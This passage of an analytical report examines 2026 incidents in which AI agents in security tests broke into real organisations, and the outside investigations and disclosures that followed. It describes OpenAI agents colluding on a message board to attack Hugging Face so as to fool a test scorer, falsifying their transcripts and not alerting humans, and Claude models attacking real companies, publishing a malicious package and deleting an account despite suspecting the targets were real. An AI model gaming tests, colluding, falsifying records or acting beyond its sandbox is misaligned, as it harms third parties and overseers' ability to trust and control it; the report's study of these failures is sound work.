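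A conventional security investigation would leave most of this unanswered, because it looks for the flaws an intruder used and the systems the intruder reached. Questions about a model's motives also require unusual access. METR wanted investigators to read transcripts, interview staff, search the training data for earlier cases, and run every model involved to see whether it would misbehave again in similar situations. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would remove parts of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changed.

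### The terms OpenAI agreed to

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. A few days earlier, Greenblatt had publicly listed 13 points for OpenAI to explore. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six resemble questions in METR's proposal.

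The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the company's handling of the incident.

| | METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
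| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the models | Every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, nearly all from 7–13 July |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers "in some depth" |
| Training data | Search for earlier cases | Outside the scope |
| Whether agents would do worse | Investigate | Outside the scope |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

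The remaining agents, about 95% of the total, ran on the research model that OpenAI never planned to release. On 28 July, the day before the investigation began, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. It told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

Locking the model away was a sensible precaution after what its agents had done, but it ruled out the most informative experiment on METR's list, which was to put the model in a similar situation and observe its behavior. OpenAI could in principle have reactivated the model for a few days in a sealed environment, but it would have been hard to trust that environment three weeks after the model had broken out of another one.

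### Three visits and three sets of data

OpenAI initially planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices. It then invited them back twice, and they had more evidence each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | State of the draft afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
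| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Better understanding, but most of the relevant activity missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly complete for the main message board |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. This search finds agents that were plainly attacking Hugging Face, but it can miss agents that helped them or did something else notable.

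On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They were willing to continue without it, as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying that reconstructing the rest would take substantial additional time.

To measure the gap, the investigators then took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to agents in their transcripts. In their second draft, they warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the activity, and invited them back to look at a fuller set of transcripts.

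For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find agents that had interacted with the main message board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and identified at least a probable author for 99. They estimate that the final transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week.

The investigators learned only on their third visit, with the extra data, that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have missed this and relied on transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

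OpenAI deserves credit for fixing a weakness that it could have left for the investigators to note as a caveat in their report. The sequence also shows that the investigators had leverage even though they could not demand data. They could tell the public that data was missing, and OpenAI wanted the report to be credible.

### What the investigators added to OpenAI's account

In its first post on the attack, OpenAI wrote that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the ExploitGym test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. METR and Redwood found a different main motive.

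ExploitGym asks an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting a specified flaw. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to generate the right answer for any task without exploiting the flaw. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

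They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI gave much the same explanation of the attack on 26 August, the day METR and Redwood published. OpenAI acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, so its agreement is weaker confirmation than an independent finding would be.

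The corrected motive is more troubling than stealing an answer key, which is a familiar kind of cheating. The agents already had the answers and attacked another company to make their cheating look legitimate, which casts more doubt on whether a developer can believe its own test results.

The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In its July posts, OpenAI had not mentioned how many agents were involved.

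Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

OpenAI did not publish its prompt, but the report briefly describes the instructions. According to the investigators, they made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another approach. So OpenAI had told the agents not to cheat in this way, but the description doesn't show whether it had also told them to stay inside the test environment.

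OpenAI had asked whether the design of the test contributed to the incident, and the answer was that it had. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board. OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI's question was fair, but it was also likely to spread some of the blame to the test's developers.

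### Analysis by a model involved in the attack

The transcripts were often millions of tokens each, too long for the three investigators to read in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

The investigators caught several serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review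 the episode, and it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the action.

The investigators noticed no outright lies, but they were not confident they would have detected any. They also could not rule out that reading about agents helping each other had made the model more inclined to do the same.

This problem affects some findings more than others. The message count comes fairly directly from the board's records, and the investigators quote agents discussing the scorer at length. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, one of the more reassuring in the report, is much less secure because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol detecting deception and describing it candidly.

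A model from another company could have provided a check, though OpenAI might well have refused to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. A downloadable model run on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem. It would probably have been less capable, but it could at least have reread a sample.

### What OpenAI could change in the text

OpenAI had less formal power over this report than over METR's earlier ones. METR needed OpenAI's "review and approval" to publish an assessment of safety tests on gpt-oss-120b (METR, 2025), and its June 2026 summary of GPT-5.6 Sol was subject to the same condition. For the August report, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work.

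Since nearly all the evidence was non-public, OpenAI's right to redact still covered a great deal. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe it. The report opened with a statement that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions, so readers could tell whether the two sides had succeeded. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused any description of it, the investigators could have said so there, and readers would have known that the report had a serious gap, though not what was missing.

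The investigators describe significant cuts to the public report, but these do not look like an attempt to hide the main story. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for intellectual property reasons, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures on the scale of the tests and some context on how it had trained and used the research model. Removing the training context matters most, because the agreement had already prevented the investigators from studying how training led to the attack.

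OpenAI influenced more than the redactions. It commented on successive drafts until two days before publication, and the investigators made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Some of the comments were surely useful, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems and could point out mistakes. But METR had said that OpenAI's reviews of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol did not change its tone, and it could not say that about this investigation. OpenAI's right to redact confidential facts did not require the investigators to change their tone, so any softening was their choice.

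### The objection to scope

The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) repeated the complaint about scope in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September. Citing the New York Times, it wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" by allowing data on only one week and limiting other access. It also said that researchers' later discovery of nearly 20,000 posts suggested the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

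The investigators did receive data almost entirely from a single week, as the complaint says, but the agreement covered a slightly longer period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and the summary that METR and Redwood published with the report both give the permitted period as 7–13 July. According to the full report, OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators received almost nothing from the earlier part apart from one transcript they asked for.

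OpenAI said the period starts on 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to the internal service hosting the message board that day. It said the period ends on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face also reports cutting off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts are consistent with that date. The investigators did not have permission to check whether the June break-in was the first.

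These dates cover the attack on Hugging Face itself but are poorly suited to explaining why it happened. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, and says the agents that rebuilt the message board in July were trained while the earlier board was in use. The only June transcript the investigators saw shows agents using a message board to help one another. The agents therefore probably learned to organise during training to which the investigators had no access.

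The end date also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, from 13 to 19 July, in which they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. This attack matters less to Hugging Face than the earlier events, but it matters at least as much to anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI can control its models.

The agreement excluded OpenAI's response, so the investigators could not examine the decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, even though it fell within the official dates. Covering a longer period would not have been enough unless the investigators could also examine more questions.

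OpenAI has not explained why it left out the questions about training, wider patterns and its own response. Speed may have been part of the reason, since METR had said that a narrower first inquiry could get basic facts out sooner. Protecting trade secrets was probably another part, given what OpenAI redacted. Neither reason explains why a broader inquiry could not follow the narrow one.

As a result, OpenAI answered the most awkward questions itself. It attributed the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating, and partly to agents carrying over habits from tasks on which it had allowed them to collaborate. It also said that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim about monitoring is among the most important for judging whether the next test will be safe. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's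 report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers validated its key findings, and its claims may well be correct.

The objection to scope is well founded, judging by the published terms. OpenAI limited the investigation to what the agents did during the attack and kept outsiders from examining most of what its own staff did.

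### The objection to dependence

Some critics went further and objected to calling the report independent in any sense. They pointed out that OpenAI could refuse to let the investigators return, withhold computing resources, or choose someone else after the next incident.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators could not have kept this as income, so it gave them little financial reason to favor OpenAI, but they depended on the company for the access they needed to do the work. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third, and it turned off filters that had initially interfered with the analysis. If OpenAI had refused to make these changes, the investigators would have had much less to report.

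The best evidence for this objection is a footnote by the investigators themselves. They write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

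Few testers admit to this kind of pressure, so readers can be fairly confident that the investigators are being honest. But readers can't tell which choices of wording or emphasis the investigators made with developers' reactions in mind, only that they made some.

The critics' strongest claim, that the investigation was a whitewash, goes too far, because the published findings were unfavorable to OpenAI. The investigators reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company together, that agents had falsified some of their records, and that the main model was unavailable for testing. Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes alarmed reactions spreading on social media within hours of publication, and a debate over whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development.

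The investigators call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI's decision to bring outsiders into a live investigation and show them over a thousand unredacted transcripts deserves that praise. But the exercise would set a bad example if other developers concluded from it that they may choose which questions outside investigators examine.

One critic argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly once it learned that the agents had organised themselves before the period it could study in detail. OpenAI had already announced METR's involvement, so a withdrawal would have embarrassed the company and might have won better terms. It might also have left the public relying on OpenAI alone for information about the agents' motives and numbers. METR and Redwood probably did more good by staying, because their complaints about missing data got them most of the transcripts within three weeks.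 They had no comparable success with the excluded questions, and some critics concluded that only a law could force a developer to answer them.

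## Irregular: one misconfigured test environment, three developers

OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, all during tests run with Irregular, a security company that several developers hire. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had also got out of Irregular's tests. The public learned about Google's in September. The four developers disclosed these incidents one after another over seven weeks, and Irregular published its own account between the third and fourth disclosures.

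### The open connection

Irregular's capture-the-flag tests used fictional companies as targets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that its environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But the machines were online, so a model looking for its target could reach real systems, and it usually assumed they were part of the exercise.

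In one test, Irregular had unknowingly given the invented company a name that matched a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. In a separate incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

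Such break-ins were rare. Anthropic found six among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and adds that models usually strayed only after hundreds of turns. It also points out that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything in a hacking test, because the logs are full of hacking.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all blamed a "misconfiguration", though Anthropic also calls it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that evaluations of this kind typically have internet access. If that is right, Irregular may have set up its usual online environment while Anthropic, at least, wrote a prompt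 for an offline one.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted more of the blame in November. He told Bloomberg that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests, and mentioned time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

### From Anthropic to Irregular to the other developers

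Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. The same day, it saw signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and published its report on 30 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

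Meta confirmed its incident to reporters on Wednesday 5 August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, writes that The Information broke the story on Thursday, but that must be a day late, because Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cited The Information on Wednesday. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* and a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also date Meta's disclosure to 5 August. Meta probably spoke that day because a journalist already had the story.

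| Developer | When its models acted | When it knew | Publication | Days from knowing to publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 6 |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | 29 July | 4 August | 6 |
| Meta | Early July | Late July | 5 August | About a week |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | About 50 |

Most of the delay in telling the victims came before anyone had discovered the break-ins. The earliest incidents in Anthropic's July report dated from April, so at least one organisation waited 88 days or more to hear about a break-in. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

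Anthropic admitted that it and Irregular could both have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A month later, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Fortune she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to detect the behaviour. Lahav says Irregular corrected the problem in a day. But nobody had noticed it for about three months, or about six counting a January incident that Anthropic added in September.

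Anthropic could also have avoided a smaller delay. It had enough evidence on Thursday to stop its own tests but did not tell Irregular until Monday. Irregular was also testing other developers' models, and an earlier call might have got the connection closed before the weekend. Anthropic may have wanted to rule out a false alarm first, and neither company reports a break-in during those four days. Still, it would be more sensible to warn whoever runs the environment immediately and confirm the details later.

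Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of a company's habits than OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, because Anthropic's victims suspected nothing and the company could probably have told them privately without disclosing the incident publicly. OpenAI and Meta were under more pressure by the time they spoke, because Anthropic had publicly named Irregular and reporters knew which company to ask about.

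### Google's seven weeks

Google chose to tell the victims privately and did not disclose the incidents publicly at first. On 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Axios that it had notified "all relevant labs" in late July. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had not gone public because it didn't think the incidents required it.

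Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. Her statement didn't include the date of the contact. According to Sabin, the model stopped once it identified the companies it had reached as real, which was better behaviour than Opus 4.7's.

So Google's conduct towards the three companies is defensible, as long as it called them promptly. Its silence did more harm to everyone else. For seven weeks, lawmakers and security researchers discussed the fault as if it had affected three developers, when it had affected four. Google could have corrected this in a couple of sentences without identifying anybody.

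The late disclosure also changed how some people interpreted the earlier ones. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents would tell us about the models' capabilities if four developers had each lost control of a model, but that a single faulty environment points to a problem with managing a supplier. This is a useful correction to headlines about a wave of escapes, but it is somewhat overstated, because no setting at Irregular explains why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real. Constantin also dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's began by April and Meta's was in July.

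### What each developer told the public

Anthropic published by far the longest account, a report of well over 2,000 words that describes each incident and includes passages that make its models look bad. OpenAI wrote fewer than 300 words about Irregular, in a post that also covered a separate incident at UK AISI. Meta and Google answered reporters with short statements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
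| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model | Not named | Not named at first, later Muse Spark 1.1 | Gemini |
| Organisations entered | Three | One website | One | Three |
| Account of the cause | A misunderstanding and a misconfiguration, which either company might have caught | A misconfiguration in the test environment | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Irregular has changed its testing processes |

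None of the three developers named a victim. Anthropic said it was withholding most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected, and promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack within a week. Not naming victims seems to me the right general policy for any developer, because a company that has just learned of a break-in should get to decide whether its customers read about it in the news.

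Withholding the model's name is harder to justify, because it doesn't protect the victim. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol in the half of its post about UK AISI but no model in the half about Irregular. The model may have been unreleased, or Irregular may not yet have finished its audit. OpenAI also didn't say when the attack happened, so readers can't work out how long the website's owner went without a warning. OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified" but didn't say whether it or Irregular had notified them.

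Meta told Fortune in August that it would publish a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts. It has at least partly kept that promise by disclosing the date, the model and the damage, which were the main gaps in its first statement. According to Meta's account, as reported by EconoTimes, a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability during an evaluation in early July, accessed information and changed a website's database. Meta also said its security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

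The developers also divided the blame differently. In its statement, Meta blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration. Anthropic listed precautions that it and Irregular had both missed, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is generous to Irregular and probably accurate, since Anthropic wrote the prompt that wrongly told Claude it was offline.

Anthropic was less hard on its models. It judged the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, and ended by listing differences from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most of the differences are real. Claude had used access that was already open, while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in how it compared with a rival, and it made the comparison a week after finding the problem. Within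 about a month, it took a harsher view of its models' behaviour.

### Irregular's statements

Irregular first commented through its press office, which told Reuters on 5 August that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. It said the incident did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were "no current open issues".

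The remark about a sandbox escape is accurate, since the models didn't need to break out of anything, but it doesn't help Irregular much. A tester could fairly blame bad luck if the models had escaped through an ingenious new attack. But Matthew Mittelsteadt of IAPS told Semafor that keeping tested models offline was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

 

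The word "sophisticated" is more arguable. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* contrasts it with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package. The model's techniques were mostly basic, but it was very persistent.

The Record also asked Irregular whether other clients had the same problem. Irregular replied that its investigation was ongoing and that it could not "go into further details". According to its later statement, Irregular had already told every relevant developer, which would include Google.

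Irregular published its own account on 14 August. It describes the test whose fictional company name matched a real one, which simulated a malicious employee trying to reach a production database. The company's staff had checked the name but missed the match. The account also reports that models from several customers attacked the same real domain. Adding up the developers' figures gives eight victim organisations, but this probably counts the same organisation more than once.

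Two statements in the post fit poorly with what other companies have disclosed. Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic had reported that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The matching name doesn't explain the PyPI attack or the scan of 9,000 targets, and Irregular barely discusses either.

Irregular also wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. Perhaps Google had already told Irregular that it would not comment. Even so, most readers would have concluded that the three developers already in the news were the only customers affected.

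Security specialists criticized Irregular's postmortem. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also complained that the post had no dates and nothing an outsider could check. He thought Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of customers' systems was probably true but potentially misleading, because the models had broken into third parties' systems.

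Woodward's criticisms hold up well. The Record is less fair in reporting that Irregular did not say whether anyone had notified the affected third parties. Irregular wrote in its post that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", though it didn't say when or by whom.

### Why a commercial tester may be slow to speak

Confidentiality is the most obvious reason. OpenAI's published contract clauses treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and Irregular's contracts may well have similar terms. Even announcing the number of affected developers in August could have exposed a client, because reporters would have compared it with the three they knew about and called other developers to identify the rest.

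Irregular also had few clients and depended on each of them. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million and had annual revenue in the millions, and it named OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. If the cause was partly a misunderstanding, a frank account would have had to explain what Irregular's customers, who compete with one another, got wrong. In its post, Irregular handles this delicately, promising a "clearer process" for agreeing on each test's setup.

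Publishing details also carried a legal risk. The models had entered the systems of organisations that never agreed to a test, and any date or admission Irregular published could have been used in a lawsuit. The Record asked Irregular and the three developers whether any victims were considering legal action, and none answered.

Irregular had some bargaining power with the developers, however. 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article based on CNBC's reporting, quotes Sundeep Bhimireddy, who runs the startup Von AI, as saying that few organisations have the skills to test leading models this way. Developers who need such tests can't easily drop one of the few firms that offer them. Irregular could probably have published the dates of the fault, the number of organisations attacked and the date of each notice, without naming a client or a victim.

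A tester that works for several developers knows things that none of them do. Anthropic could count the victims of incidents involving Claude, but not of those involving Gemini. Only Irregular could tell the public how large the problem was across all three developers, and it had more reasons than anyone to leave that to others.

### New requirements for testers

Semafor reported on 7 August that Irregular had first responded by cutting off all internet access for the models it tests, and would not restore access until it had a new way to contain them. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Irregular has also promised a white paper on running such tests securely, but as of 3 November it had not announced a publication date.

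Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and on 31 August it announced that they had resumed under new practices. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. By default, the tests must run in a hardened environment with no internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, the tester should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. During the test, an automated monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and should alert a person and end the run if the model goes out of bounds.

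Two of the requirements address mistakes in test design. Testers should check that each task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere, as happened in two of Anthropic's three incidents. Prompts should give instructions instead of making claims about the environment. "You should not access the internet" applies whatever the settings are, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false if somebody leaves a connection open, and then gives the model a reason to think that real systems are simulated.

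These rules are sensible, and several of them might each have prevented the break-ins, but they cover prevention and detection, not disclosure. Anthropic's published list sets no deadline for a tester to tell the developer about an incident, and it doesn't specify who contacts a victim or who warns other developers using the same environment. OpenAI had promised on 4 August to review its arrangements for outside tests, including "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident.

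Other testers had reason to check their own records. On 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its evaluations, and that it would share a more detailed update soon. It didn't say how many runs it had scanned or how it had searched them, so the result is hard to compare with Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs. The list of posts on METR's website, which runs to 5 November, includes no such update.

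## Anthropic's revised account and its agreement with METR

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic called the break-ins during Irregular's tests closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It largely withdrew that judgement on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had also found a fourth incident and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four.

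### Three accounts in six weeks

Anthropic based its July explanation on what the models had written while they worked. It had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they often described the real systems they reached as simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models believed this, "arguably reasonably". It expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its most recent model had stopped after realising that its target was real.

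On 31 August Anthropic identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one, and said it did not yet know whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. Nine days later it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims only on what Claude said it believed, and it said it had made them because it wanted to disclose quickly.

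In its revised account, Anthropic named two forms of misalignment. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

| | 30 July | 31 August | 9 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Mainly operational | Operational, plus "motivated reasoning" and recklessness | A misconfiguration that exposed biased reasoning and recklessness |
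| Did the models think the targets were simulated? | Mostly yes | Unresolved | Their statements are not enough to tell |
| The newest model's decision to stop | A reason for optimism | Not discussed | Possibly luck |
| Incidents disclosed | Three | Three | Four |
| METR's review | Under discussion | Planned | Agreement signed |

In July, Anthropic had already published some of the evidence against its first explanation, enough for a careful reader to doubt it. It reported that before Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, the model wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

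### The evidence behind the change

Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts more thoroughly and then ran experiments on them. In one, they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly described only 1% that way during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently in the middle of its task.

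The researchers also went back to chosen points in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have made it stop. When the researchers added such signs at the point where it was about to commit to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as without the added signs.

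Mythos 5 gave up its original upload route in every rerun only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of reruns. The July explanation was therefore partly right, because the model did respond to certainty. But it was reckless to carry on when it had good reason to suspect that the harm would be real.

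Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, as Anthropic had reported in July, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate at which the model acted against it barely changed, from about 69% to 67%. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Permission seems to have affected what Opus 4.7 did, but the model almost never checked whether it had any.

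The most reassuring part of the July post was that the internal research model had stopped once it recognised a real company. The reruns weakened that reassurance more than any other in the post. When the researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It might still have stopped later, since a small chance of stopping at each action adds up over many actions, but Anthropic could not tell whether it would have.

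In July, Anthropic had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database. In September, it also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. Correcting these facts about the harm to a victim did not depend on any theory of what a model believes.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that taught it to accept a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. Its tests at the time had shown only a small difference in alignment. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it found no single root cause. This decision was Anthropic's alone, unlike the failure it had described in July, which it shared with Irregular.

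### How far to trust the new explanation

Anthropic cautioned that the edited transcripts can't reproduce the original conditions perfectly, and that many reruns started in the middle of an attack, so the model may have continued what it was already doing. The researchers also relied heavily on AI graders and could not check every grade by hand. They are most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as reruns with and without an added clue, and less confident in any single percentage.

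They also used interpretability tools, which try to translate the models' internal activity into words. These gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. But the tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic called the results inconclusive on their own. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

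To see how other models would behave, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test with no legitimate solution and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't predict how often models would take such actions in ordinary use.

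Anthropic presents the newer models as an improvement on Mythos 5, and they are. However, its chart for the same test puts Opus 4.7 at 22% and Opus 4.6 at 21%, lower than either newer model, even though Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company. This comparison supports Anthropic's reservations about using the test to rank its models precisely. Mythos 5 may have been unusually bad, with no steady trend across the models before and after it.

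The harsher findings deserve more trust than a company's statements about itself usually do, because Anthropic gained little by publishing them. It benefits more from claiming that newer models behave better and that the safeguards on its products would have blocked the attacks, so an outside investigator could usefully concentrate on those claims.

Outsiders can examine one incident for themselves, because Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack. In July it promised to release the transcript within a week, but it seems to have done so about five weeks late, together with the new explanation. Until then, anyone who wanted to test the July explanation had to rely on the extracts and summaries Anthropic had chosen.

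### The fourth incident and the larger search

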